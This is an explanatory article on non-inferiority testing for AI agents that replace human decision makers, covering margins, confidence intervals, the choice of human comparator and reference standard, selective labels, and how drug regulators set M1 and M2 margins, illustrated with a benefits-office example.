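# Non-inferiority testing for AI agents that replace human decision makers

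## What does it mean to show that an agent is no worse than a person?

A non-inferiority test is a statistical check that a new option is no more than a stated amount worse than an established one. Drug companies and regulators use it to compare a new medicine with one that already works. Researchers now use it to compare an AI system with a person, such as a doctor reading heart traces or an analyst reverse-engineering unknown software. A passing result is a reason to let the system take over the work, and the strength of that reason depends on what the test can establish.

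The AI system being tested is an *agent* if it makes or carries out decisions without a person deciding each case. The *comparator* is the established option that the agent has to match, here a defined group of people working in a defined way. Their measured performance is the *human baseline*. The *reference standard* is the procedure for settling which decisions were right, and the *error rate* is the share of decisions that are wrong by that standard.

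Suppose caseworkers at a benefits office decide 1,000 claims, and a careful review finds that they got 100 wrong. The office runs an agent on the same claims, and the agent gets 115 wrong. The error rates are 10% and 11.5%, so the agent's excess error is 1.5 percentage points. Some of that gap is luck, and on another 1,000 claims the agent might have done slightly better than the staff. Can the office say that the agent is no worse than its staff?

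### Why "no significant difference" proves little

The conventional way to compare two error rates is to test a *null hypothesis*, here the assumption that the agent and the caseworkers have the same true error rate. The statistician calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if that assumption were true. If the probability is below 5%, the difference counts as statistically significant. For the 15 extra errors it is roughly 20%, so the office could truthfully report "no significant difference".

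Finding no statistically significant difference between the agent and the staff does not show that they perform equally well. The test assumes they are equal, and this result means only that the data were not strong enough to reject that assumption. A study of 20 claims would almost never reject it unless the agent were very bad. If this result counted as proof of equality, an office that wanted its agent declared equal to the staff would have an incentive to run the smallest study it could.

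Medical researchers have long made the mistake of treating the lack of a significant difference as evidence of equivalence. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates 20 percentage points apart.

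Comparisons of AI with doctors have gone the same way. Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI*, pooled diagnostic studies published up to June 2024 and found no significant difference between the models and non-expert physicians. The physicians were ahead by 0.6 points, with a range of uncertainty running from 14.5 points behind the models to 15.7 points ahead of them. Those data fit a world in which the models were far worse than non-expert doctors, and they fit the opposite world about as well. The announcement of the result, Osaka Metropolitan University's *Generative AI's diagnostic capabilities comparable to non-specialist doctors* (2025), nevertheless made a finding of parity out of it. Against physicians of all kinds the models trailed by 9.9 points, and that gap too was "not significant".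 (The models are old, so none of this bears on what current ones can do.)

According to a University of Oxford announcement of research on the problem, about half of research papers and conference presentations misread a null finding as evidence of equivalence. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* avoids this mistake when it covers a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without help from the language model GPT-4. Those with the model scored 2 points higher, with a range from 4 points lower to 8 points higher. The review treats this as a null finding and expressly declines to call it evidence of equivalence.

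### The reversed hypotheses

A non-inferiority test moves the burden of proof onto the agent. Before seeing any data, the office fixes a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss against the comparator that it will tolerate. Suppose it settles on 5 percentage points. Defending such a number takes work of its own, which starts from M1, the whole benefit that the caseworkers bring, and arrives at M2, the most of that benefit the office can afford to lose. Write $p_A$ for the agent's true error rate, $p_H$ for the caseworkers' and $M$ for the margin. The hypotheses are then:

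- Null hypothesis: $p_A - p_H \geq M$. The agent is worse by the margin or more.
- Alternative hypothesis: $p_A - p_H < M$. The agent is worse by less than the margin, or equal, or better.

The "true" rate is the rate over all the claims of this kind that the office might have drawn, of which the 1,000 are a sample. The formulation follows the US drug regulator's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (FDA, 2016), but uses errors in place of a drug's benefits. The starting assumption is now that the agent is unacceptably bad, and a study with too few claims will fail to reject it.

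To decide between the hypotheses, the office needs a *confidence interval*, a range around the observed difference that allows for chance. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of the 95% intervals calculated from it would contain the true difference. In the claims example, where the agent and the staff decided the same cases, the interval runs from about −0.8 to 3.8 points. Loosely speaking, the data are compatible with the agent being anywhere from 0.8 points better than the staff to 3.8 points worse.

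The agent passes if the upper end of the interval for its excess error lies below the margin. Here the upper end is 3.8 and the margin is 5, so the agent passes.

The rule limits the risk of wrongly passing an agent to 2.5%. A 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time, half of that on each side. If the agent's true excess were exactly 5 points, the upper end would therefore fall below 5 in only 2.5% of studies, and for a worse agent it would do so less often. Statisticians call this a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. The FDA uses that level, as does the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). But *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations for the Design and Interpretation of Noninferiority Trials* (Aberegg, Hersh and Samore, 2017) examined 163 trials from five leading medical journals and found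 that about a third had used a more lenient level.

Many studies use a measure where higher is better, such as accuracy. The signs then flip, and the lower end of the interval for agent minus human must be above minus the margin. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* applies this test to AI and clinicians reading the same heart traces. The margin is 5 points, and the AI must meet it on both sensitivity (the share of real heart attacks it catches) and specificity (the share of other patients it correctly clears). *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compares AI agents with people at working out what unfamiliar software does. It sets the margin at one point on a scale of understanding and uses top human performers as the reference.

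Comparing the margin with the observed difference, rather than with the end of the interval, is a much weaker test. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on running language-model agents more economically, preregistered a rule that the observed change in success rate should be no worse than −2 points. The versions built on three different families of language model all met it. But the interval for the version using the Kimi model had a lower end of −5 points, so a loss well beyond the tolerance remained possible. In the claims example, likewise, the number to compare with 5 is 3.8, not the observed 1.5.

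Failing a non-inferiority test does not show that an agent is worse. *Stateful CARS* (2026) tested six variants of a language-model agent on just 15 tasks, and four missed a 10-point margin only because their intervals were wider than the margin. The paper attributes this to the small size of the study and estimates that a conclusive test would need ten to a hundred times as many tasks.

### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

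One interval can support several claims, depending on where it lies. To show *superiority*, the whole interval for the agent's excess error has to lie below zero. To show *non-inferiority*, it has to lie below the margin, with no limit on how far it extends in the agent's favour. To show *equivalence*, it has to lie between minus the margin and plus the margin, so an agent that is much better than the staff fails. Drug researchers once called non-inferiority trials "clinical equivalence trials", but the FDA's guidance explains that the interest is only in whether the new drug is materially worse.

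The table shows what the benefits office might have found instead, always with a 5-point margin. The figures are invented and the intervals approximate.

| Claims | Staff errors | Agent errors | Excess, in points | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 115 | 1.5 | −0.8 to 3.8 | Non-inferior |
| 200 | 20 | 23 | 1.5 | −3.6 to 6.6 | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 | −5.0 | −6.9 to −3.1 | Non-inferior and superior |
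| 1,500 | 150 | 194 | 2.9 | 1.0 to 4.9 | Non-inferior, yet worse than the staff |
| 1,000 | 100 | 140 | 4.0 | 1.6 to 6.4 | Worse than the staff; non-inferiority not shown |
| 1,000 | 100 | 180 | 8.0 | 5.5 to 10.5 | Worse by more than the margin |

The 200-claim study has the same error rates as the original, and a conventional test would find no significant difference in either. Only the original, which is larger, can rule out a loss of 5 points. Its result would also pass as equivalent within 5 points either way, though not within 3, and the FDA expects a tighter margin for equivalence than is usual for non-inferiority. The agent with 50 errors is superior and therefore non-inferior, but its advantage over the staff is too large for it to be equivalent.

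In the oddest row, the one with 1,500 claims, the interval lies wholly below 5, so the agent passes. The interval also lies wholly above zero, so the agent makes statistically significantly more mistakes than the caseworkers. The FDA includes this pattern among its illustrations of possible trial results and counts it as a demonstration of non-inferiority.

Aberegg and colleagues found three cases among 182 comparisons in which a new treatment was significantly worse than the old one but still passed as non-inferior. In one, radiotherapy aimed at part of the breast led to more local recurrence of cancer than treatment of the whole breast. The difference was 0.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.4, and the newer therapy passed because the margin was 2.5 points. In another 15 comparisons, the new treatment was significantly worse but the interval straddled the margin,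 so the result was officially "inconclusive". *Reporting of noninferiority and equivalence randomized trials* (Piaggio, Elbourne and colleagues, 2006) set the standard for that classification. One of these 15 was a trial of antibiotics against surgery for appendicitis. Antibiotics failed 27 points more often, but the result was inconclusive because the margin was 24 points and the interval began at about 21.

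Aberegg and colleagues objected that the scheme is lopsided. A new treatment that is significantly better than the old one is called "superior", while one that is significantly worse by a similar amount may be called "non-inferior" or "inconclusive". The objection is fair, and the practical response is to publish the interval along with the verdict. The term "non-inferior" is also misleading. The FDA warns that it uses the term in a special sense, and that a drug may meet the standard without being even nearly as effective as its comparator. An office with the 1,500-claim result could say that its agent makes fewer than 5 extra errors per 100 claims, but not that the agent is as good as its staff.

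### From drug trials to replacing people

Non-inferiority testing grew out of an ethical problem in drug trials. The clearest way to show that a drug works is to compare it with a placebo, but when an effective treatment already prevents death or irreversible harm, doctors cannot ethically give half the patients a placebo instead. So investigators compare the new drug with the existing one (an *active-controlled* trial) and try to show that any shortfall in its effect is small enough that it still works. US regulations have addressed trials of this kind since at least 1985, but they became common much later. Ciapponi's *Ensayos aleatorizados de no inferioridad y de equivalencia* cites a review that found one published before 1999 and more than 100 a year from 2007.

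The test comes from drug regulation, where, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), its typical purpose is to show that a new treatment beats no treatment at all, even if it is less effective than the old one. The benefits office instead needs to know how much of its caseworkers' performance it would lose by replacing them. The EMA also recognises this aim, which it calls *relative efficacy*.

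People usually accept a new option that might be slightly worse because it is better in some other way. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* gives the example of surgeons who may want to know whether a simpler operation does about as well as the standard one. Of the trials that Aberegg and colleagues reviewed, 70% stated an advantage of the new therapy, and for 11% the reviewers could not infer one. Agents usually have a clear advantage. An agent that decides a claim in seconds for a few pence is attractive as long as it is not much less accurate than a caseworker. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision-making models, defines one method as having an "efficiency gain" over another if its results are non-inferior and it uses measurably less of some resource, such as computing time or human review. The confidence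 interval for the saving must also exclude zero.

Accepting a slightly worse option is harder to justify in a benefits office than in a clinic. A patient who accepts a slightly weaker drug often gets something in return, such as fewer side effects. When a benefits office uses an agent, the office keeps the savings and claimants bear the extra mistakes. A 5-percentage-point margin allows nearly 50 extra mistakes in every 1,000 claims.

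A non-inferiority result depends on the comparator having performed as well as everyone supposed, which the study's own data cannot show. If the agent had instead made significantly fewer errors than the caseworkers, the data would support the conclusion that it was better, provided that nothing had biased the comparison. The FDA points out that if the old drug happened to have no effect in a particular trial, ruling out even a tiny difference from it shows nothing about the new one. The US regulation of 1985 contains the same warning, that similarity can mean "either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective". Suppose nine in ten of the office's claims are valid. A clerk who approved every claim without reading it would get 100 of the 1,000 wrong, exactly as many as the caseworkers did. If the caseworkers were doing no better than that clerk, an agent that passed the test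 would have matched people who were adding nothing. The two error counts, 100 and 115, cannot exclude this. They also cannot show that the study had *assay sensitivity*, the ability to detect a real difference of a given size if there is one. A careless review of the claims could make a good caseworker and a bad agent look alike. The office needs other evidence on both points.

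## Which people, and which record of the truth, set the standard?

When the benefits office compared its agent with "its caseworkers", it chose which people would represent human performance and decided that a careful review of the claims would count as the truth. Both choices are assumptions of the test, and changing either one could have reversed the verdict on the same agent.

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much test conditions affect human scores. They put the same 960 questions about images to 20 AI models and to people recruited online. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they got 67% right, and 13 of the 20 models beat them. When they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked, they got 81% right, and only 6 models beat them. Readers of AI results can seldom check these conditions. Of the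 101 reports introducing tests of this kind that Kang and colleagues reviewed, 52 gave no human score, and only one of the others stated a time limit for the people tested.

### Choosing the people

"Human level" has no meaning until someone says which humans. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that claims to have reached human level depend on choosing a favourable group without saying so. The office could compare the agent with several groups. The table below, again using invented figures, changes only the comparator and keeps the agent's error rate at 11.5% and the margin at 5 points.

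| Comparator | Error rate | Agent's excess, in points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All caseworkers, working as usual | 10% | 1.5 | Passes |
| The same caseworkers without their usual database | 14% | −2.5 | Passes easily |
| The most accurate fifth of caseworkers | 6% | 5.5 | Cannot pass |
| Two caseworkers, with a senior colleague settling disagreements | 2.8% | 8.7 | Cannot pass |

The last row assumes that each caseworker errs on 10% of claims and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both are wrong on 1% of claims, and those errors stand. They disagree on 18%, which go to a senior colleague who also errs 10% of the time. This adds errors on 1.8% of all claims, for a total of 2.8%. Real pairs gain less because people tend to make mistakes on the same hard claims. Still, if an organisation already uses pairs, comparing the agent with one person working alone sets the standard too low. If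 the agent will replace only the second reader, the fair test compares a pair that includes the agent with a pair that doesn't.

Published AI evaluations differ just as widely in the human standard they use. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills relevant to biosecurity, compares models with the mean score of qualified biologists. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing AI experiments, uses the best of at least two human attempts at each task. If two equally good experts each solve half the tasks, and luck decides which half, the best attempt per task succeeds 75% of the time, a higher standard than either expert can meet. By contrast, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That suits its purpose of comparing AI systems with the general population, but a benefits office would learn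 little from knowing that its agent decides claims better than people who have never done so.

Tools can matter as much as people. A well-known comparison on difficult published medical cases had general physicians work without a search engine, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out, and few physicians work that way. The biologists in *ABC-Bench* could not use AI, and the organisers checked screenshots to make sure. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can build other AI agents, the two people who attempted each task could use a current AI coding assistant. The agent trailed the better of the two on most tasks. (Its own score was a mean over three successful builds, so any failed builds did not count against it.)

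When an office is deciding whether to replace people with an agent, the most defensible comparator is whoever would otherwise decide the cases, with the tools they would have. If the realistic alternative is a caseworker with an AI assistant, the office should test the agent against that combination. The office may want to set a higher standard, for instance because it is unhappy with its current staff's work, but then it should say so and name the group it is using for comparison.

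### Testing the people properly

Once the office has chosen the group, it has to measure that group's performance without understating it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what developers should report when they test AI models for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. The part on human baselines leans heavily on a 2025 paper by Wei and others. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites the same paper for the common faults in this work: small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models facing different test questions, and no statement of uncertainty. Under the standard, a report should give:

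- the number of participants, their qualifications, and how the evaluators recruited them, including anything likely to bias the sample;
- the participants' scores with a measure of uncertainty, and any difference between their test and the model's;
- the time they had, the time they took, and the tools and sources they could use;
- what motivated them to do well, and any sign that they were not trying.

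McCaslin and colleagues warn that people who lack time, tools or motivation will set an artificially low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. In their field, that error at least favours caution. In a test of whether an agent can replace staff, the same error makes the agent look better than it is and helps it pass.

Pay is easy to neglect. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI. Of the 88 that described how they paid participants, 41 mentioned a flat fee but no bonus. A bonus probably has a modest effect, at least on short tasks. *ChatBench* (2025) ran one pilot study with pay for correct answers and one without, and average accuracy on mathematics questions was higher with the incentive in 19 of 27 comparisons. A formal trial raises the opposite worry. Caseworkers who know that the result may decide whether they keep their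 jobs may take more care than usual, which would make the baseline too high. Using decisions from past files avoids both problems, provided the agent sees only what the caseworker saw.

A study needs enough people as well as enough cases, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend calculating the number of participants in advance. Two people per task, as in *AppSci-Bench*, are too few to show how much competent people differ, and that variation affects the test's margin of error.

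### How equal skill can look like inferiority

Even a well-run test of the right people can mislead if it compares the algorithm only with their average. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) show in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* that an algorithm can beat a group's average even when it has no information that the group's members lack.

The setting is a health check in which doctors decide whether a couple planning a child is at high risk of an abnormal birth. Two rates describe each doctor. The *true positive rate* is the share of abnormal births that the doctor flagged, and the *false positive rate* is the share of normal births that the doctor flagged. A doctor who flags couples more readily will score higher on both. The *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic") joins all the pairs of rates that a doctor with given information can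 reach, from the strictest threshold for flagging to the loosest. Better information raises the whole curve.

Suppose two doctors are equally well informed and differ only in their thresholds. Both have the ROC curve $\text{TPR} = \sqrt{\text{FPR}}$, and each sees 1,000 couples, 100 of whom will have an abnormal birth.

| | Abnormal births flagged | Normal births flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant doctor | 10 of 100 (10%) | 9 of 900 (1%) |
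| Quick doctor | 70 of 100 (70%) | 441 of 900 (49%) |
| Both doctors together | 80 of 200 (40%) | 450 of 1,800 (25%) |
| Algorithm on the same curve, with one threshold | 100 of 200 (50%) | 450 of 1,800 (25%) |

The algorithm catches 20 more abnormal births with exactly as many false alarms. Yet it has the same information as the doctors, and if it used either doctor's threshold it would get that doctor's results. The gap appears because the curve bends. The average of two points lies halfway along the straight line between them, and that line runs below the curve. If $g$ is the curve and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the doctors' false positive rates, then

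$$\frac{g(\alpha_1) + g(\alpha_2)}{2} < g\left(\frac{\alpha_1 + \alpha_2}{2}\right)$$

whenever the two rates differ. This is a case of Jensen's inequality.

The 20 extra cases would be a real gain for patients, but the hospital could get the same gain by having both doctors use one threshold. The problem is worse in a non-inferiority test, because averaging the doctors' results lowers the standard the agent has to meet. An agent that flagged 40% of abnormal births and 25% of normal ones would match the doctors' average and pass, although either doctor could have caught 50% of abnormal births with the same number of false alarms.

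Feng and colleagues therefore compare the algorithm with each doctor separately. For each doctor, they estimate which pairs of underlying rates of flagging abnormal and normal births are plausible, given how many patients that doctor saw. They replace the doctor only if a single threshold for the algorithm is at least 95% likely to do as well or better on both rates. They applied this rule to 584 doctors in China who had each assessed more than 300 couples, about 584,000 couples in all, and replaced 269 (46%) of the doctors. On cases held back for checking, the doctors alone had flagged 22.6% of abnormal births and 20.7% of normal ones. The remaining doctors and the algorithm together flagged more of the abnormal births (33.2%) and fewer of the normal ones (18.6%).

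By those figures, the human baseline was also weak. Flagging 20.7% of couples at random would catch about 20.7% of abnormal births, and the doctors caught only two percentage points more. This is partly because the figures average across very different thresholds, but an agent that only matched these doctors as a group would still have done little better than chance.

The result depended heavily on the burden of proof. When the researchers made the algorithm the default and kept a doctor only on strong evidence that the doctor was better, just 6 or 7 of the 584 stayed. For about 310 doctors, more than half, the data were too weak to show whether the doctor or the algorithm was better, so who did the job depended on the default. Doctors with many patients were also more likely to be replaced, because there was more evidence against them.

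The method assumes that each doctor applies the same threshold to every patient. But a doctor might reasonably use a lower threshold where a missed problem would be especially serious, and the researchers acknowledge that a perfectly informed doctor who did so could still fall below the algorithm's curve. They looked for a link between how readily doctors flagged couples and how risky their patients were, which would be a sign of varying thresholds, and found no strong evidence of one.

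### Who decides what was right

In that study, the birth itself was the reference standard. Nobody can dispute a later outcome, but using one as the standard does not test people and algorithms on equal terms. The algorithm had learned from birth records to predict exactly what the researchers would score, while the doctors had a wider job. If a doctor's warning led a couple to get treatment and the birth then went well, the warning would count as a false alarm. An outcome also depends partly on luck, which no decision maker could have foreseen.

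When no outcome will ever show whether a decision was right, evaluators often turn to a panel of experts. A panel favours whoever works from the same information as its members. Suppose the reviewers at the benefits office read only the file. If a caseworker phoned the claimant and made a correct decision based on something that never reached the file, the panel would mark that decision wrong. It would agree with the agent, which also read only the file. A panel that shares the staff's training and habits can instead favour the staff, since it may forgive the mistakes that everyone in the office makes.

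The easiest standard to apply is agreement with colleagues, which treats the majority's answer as correct. It favours conventional decision makers over perceptive ones, and an agent that learned from the office's old decisions may do very well on it. It can also count an agent's correct answers as errors. Kang and colleagues could measure how often this would happen because their image questions had known answers. Even under the best viewing conditions, each model got between 32 and 71 of the 960 questions right when most people got them wrong. Scoring by human agreement would turn those correct answers into errors, worth between 3 and 7 percentage points, and would count any mistake the model shared with the majority as correct. Effects of that size could use up the office's whole non-inferiority margin.

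Before choosing a standard, the office should check whether the staff or the agent helped create it. Staff should not grade claims they decided, and the agent's training data should not include the panel's answers.

### When the decision hides the answer

Sometimes a decision prevents the outcome that would show whether it was right. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, and bail is the standard example. A judge in an American court may release an arrested person on a promise to return, or may demand a cash deposit. If the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible. But if the judge demands cash, nobody learns what that person would have done if released without it, so the record never shows that a demand was needless. Scoring an algorithm only on the people whom judges released does not solve the problem, because the judges chose that sample.

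Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, avoid part of the problem with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on a risk score calculated from the arrested person's age and criminal history. In the other half, the same judge decided without it.

Because the cases were divided at random, the share of people who would stay out of trouble if released should be the same in both halves. Suppose that unknown share is 70%. If 50% of the people in one half go free and stay out of trouble, the judge must have needlessly demanded cash from the other 20%. If 47% do so in the second half, the judge must have needlessly demanded cash from 23%. The difference is 3 points, and it would still be 3 points if the true share were 65% or 80%. The trial can therefore show whether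 the recommendations change the judge's error rate, even though it cannot measure the rate itself. This assumes that the recommendation affects the arrested person only through the judge's decision.

Estimating how the algorithm would do alone is harder because it never decided a case. When the judge demanded cash from someone the algorithm would have released, the outcome of that release is unknown. The researchers therefore calculate the best and worst results compatible with the data. The random assignment narrows the range between them, because the judge released some kinds of people more often in one half than in the other.

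The analysis used interim data on 1,891 first arrests, which the researchers present as an illustration of the method. The main outcome was arrest for a new crime.

- Human with AI: seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate, although it made the judge agree with the score about 5.6 points more often.
- AI alone: the score would have led to substantially more needless demands for cash than the judge's own decisions. The difference in releases followed by a new crime was not significant.
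- Human alone: the judge's decisions came out clearly better than the score's if a needless demand counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. With lower weights the data did not settle the question, and the score never came out clearly better.

Llama 3, a language model now several generations old, received the same information and was also harsher than the judge. The finding about the judge with AI is a null result of the kind Altman and Bland warned about. The researchers describe the estimates as relatively precise, but they set no margin, so the result does not show that the recommendations are harmless.

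Selective labels make a non-inferiority test much harder for an agent to pass. To be safe, the office would have to assume the worst about every case whose outcome it cannot see, and there are more of these cases when the agent disagrees with the staff more often. In Dane County, the judge and the score disagreed in roughly three cases in ten. Unlike a court, the benefits office can reopen a random sample of refused claims and find out which ones were valid.

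### The careful and competent driver

British law uses "careful and competent" human drivers as the comparator for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write a statement of safety principles for deciding which self-driving vehicles may use the roads, and must frame the principles so that these vehicles will be at least as safe as such drivers. Courts and police already used the phrase "careful and competent", which is the legal benchmark for judging human driving, according to the *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*.

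The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), describes how the standard was chosen. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had considered three comparators: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The government regards "careful and competent" as stricter than average because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Careful and competent drivers are therefore an idealised group rather than a sample of the drivers whom the vehicles would replace.

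The phrase does not yet have a numerical definition. The draft statement lists ten principles, such as keeping control of the vehicle and responding to hazards in good time, and assessors would judge whether a vehicle follows them. The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it for three reasons. Trials in Britain are too small to show statistically whether a vehicle meets such a target, collision records are unreliable in some areas, and the figures would be available only after the vehicle was on the road. The department argues that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. This is a plausible inference, but there is no measured human baseline or margin to test it against.

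The tenth principle comes closest to defining the comparator. Under it, any human-driver data a developer relies on should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Collision statistics do not isolate such drivers, so someone would have to find them and measure how they drive. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reported that the consultation would run until 9 September 2026 and that the final statement would go to Parliament in 2027.

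The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard for systems that keep a car in its lane. The standard defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. A researcher could recruit people who meet that description, put them and the vehicle through the same situations, and count the errors each makes.

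## How much worse may the agent be?

The benefits office tested its agent against a margin of 5 percentage points and never explained why it chose that number. With a margin of 3 points, the agent would have failed on the same 1,000 claims, because its confidence interval reached 3.8. Anyone can get a pass by choosing a wide enough margin, so a pass means little unless the margin is justified.

Drug regulators justify a non-inferiority margin in two steps. They start with M1, the established drug's whole benefit over no treatment, and then set M2, the part of that benefit that patients could acceptably lose. M2 usually becomes the margin.

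### M1 and M2 in a drug trial

The FDA illustrates the steps with reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks that was compared with an older drug, streptokinase. Earlier placebo-controlled trials, when pooled, showed that streptokinase lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval starting at 2.1. M1 was set at the cautious end of that interval, 2.1 points. Clinicians judged that a new drug should keep at least half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial therefore had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase. It did so (on a one-sided 95% interval, which is more lenient than usual), and the drug was approved.

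The lower end of the interval matters because the estimate may be too high. If streptokinase saved only 2.2 lives per 100 patients, a drug that saved nobody could pass a test with a margin of 2.6.

M2 can be smaller than M1 but never larger, even if doctors would regard a larger loss as trivial. If the old drug's entire benefit is 1 point and doctors do not care about differences below 3, a 3-point margin would allow a drug that does nothing, or does harm. The FDA is also stricter about a narrow miss on M1 than on M2. A trial that cannot rule out a loss of M1 gives no assurance that the drug works at all, but the FDA may still accept a trial that rules out a loss of more than 52% of the benefit when M2 was set at 50%.

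Preserving half of the benefit is a convention, adopted partly for practical reasons. The FDA says that trials able to show that a new drug preserves more than half of a heart drug's benefit would usually be too large to run. For antibiotics, which have a large effect compared with no treatment, the usual margin is 10 to 15 percentage points.

The drug industry objected to M2 from the start. EFSPI (2025), a federation of statisticians in the industry, called the choice of M2 subjective in its comments on the FDA's 2010 draft. It argued that ruling out a loss of M1 should be enough, since a placebo-controlled trial has to show only that a drug has some effect. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the final version offered no new definition. The objection has some force when the question is whether a drug works, but much less when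 an office wants to replace its staff, since an agent could beat a useless alternative and still be far worse than the staff.

The European Medicines Agency says that setting the margin at a fraction of the old drug's benefit does not in itself justify it. If the old drug has a very large effect, half of it may be far too much to lose. The agency wants the margin justified by what the loss would mean for patients, using advice from experts or patient representatives and earlier trials in which people judged a difference of that size to be irrelevant. It also says the margin should be considerably smaller than the benefit of the least effective treatment that doctors still accept.

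### Fixed-margin and synthesis methods

Researchers tested reteplase with the *fixed-margin* approach, in which they use the old trials to set a single number, the margin, before the new trial starts and then test against it. The *synthesis* approach sets no margin in advance. It combines old and new data in one calculation to test whether the new drug keeps a chosen share of the old drug's benefit.

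The European draft works through one example both ways. The old drug beats placebo by 13 units on some scale, with an interval from 10 to 16, so M1, the lower end, is 10. To preserve at least 60% of that, the margin can be at most 4. The new drug scores 5 units better than the old one, with an interval from −1 to 11. The lower end, −1, is above −4, so the drug passes.

Let $d$ be the new drug's advantage over the old one, $h$ the old drug's advantage over placebo, and $q$ the share to be preserved. Each estimate has a standard error, a measure of its uncertainty: $SE_N$ in the new trial and $SE_H$ in the historical ones. The two approaches pass the drug if

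$$\text{fixed margin:}\quad d + (1-q)h - 1.96\left[SE_N + (1-q)SE_H\right] > 0$$

$$\text{synthesis:}\quad d + (1-q)h - 1.96\sqrt{SE_N^2 + (1-q)^2 SE_H^2} > 0$$

The two approaches differ only in how they combine the uncertainties. The fixed-margin approach adds them, as if the errors in both sets of trials had favored the new drug by the full margin of error. Independent errors seldom line up that way, so the synthesis approach takes the square root of the sum of their squares instead. This is always smaller than the plain sum, so the fixed-margin approach is always more cautious.

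In the European example, $SE_N$ is 3.06 and $SE_H$ is 1.53. A new drug would have to score at least 2.0 units better than the old one to pass the fixed-margin test, but only 0.9 units better to pass the synthesis test.

Both methods depend on the constancy assumption, that the old drug still works as well as it did in the historical trials. The fixed margin is more cautious, which gives some protection if the drug now works less well. The FDA generally recommends the fixed margin for ruling out a loss of M1, and accepts synthesis for M2. When an agent replaces people, the fixed margin also has the advantage of being in units that people can discuss. A benefits office can more easily ask claimants whether they would tolerate 2 extra mistakes per 100 claims than whether it is enough to preserve 60% of an effect whose size it has not stated.

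### What human judgement adds

For a human comparator, M1 is the difference between the staff's performance and that of a *no-skill rule*, a policy that needs no judgement. Examples include approving every claim, refusing every claim, or refusing a fixed share at random. An office should use whichever of these rules performs best, because a weak substitute for the placebo overstates how useful the staff are.

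Suppose that 2% of claims are fraudulent and that staff are wrong on 1.5% of all claims, counting both the frauds they pay and the honest claims they refuse. Approving everything is wrong on 2%. M1 is therefore 0.5 points. (Strictly it is lower, because the cautious end of the interval would be about 0.2.) A margin of 1 point sounds demanding, but it is twice what the staff contribute. Over 10,000 claims the figures might look like this:

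| | Frauds caught, of 200 | Honest claims approved, of 9,800 | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 120 (60%) | 9,730 (99.3%) | 150 (1.5%) |
| Approving everything | 0 (0%) | 9,800 (100%) | 200 (2%) |

An agent that approved everything would have an excess error of 0.5 points, with an interval from about 0.2 to 0.8. The interval lies below the margin of 1 point, so the office could stop checking for fraud altogether and still pass the non-inferiority test.

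The two middle columns show the problem. Sensitivity, here the share of frauds caught, falls from 60% to zero, more than any sensible margin would allow. This barely affects overall error because fraud is rare, so missing all of it adds few errors to the total. An office can keep such an agent from passing by setting one margin for sensitivity and another for specificity, and requiring the agent to meet both.

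But separate margins work only if the people being replaced have real skill. A rule that refuses a random 30% of claims catches 30% of frauds and approves 70% of honest claims. For any rule of this kind, sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%. The amount by which the staff's total exceeds 100% is therefore a measure of their skill, known as Youden's index:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 100\%$$

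If the two margins together exceed $J$, some rule that decides at random falls within both. The staff in the table have a $J$ of about 59 points, so no such rule falls within margins of 5 points each. The Chinese doctors who assessed couples planning a child had a $J$ of only 1.9 points, so with two 5-point margins, a program that flagged a fifth of couples at random could have replaced them.

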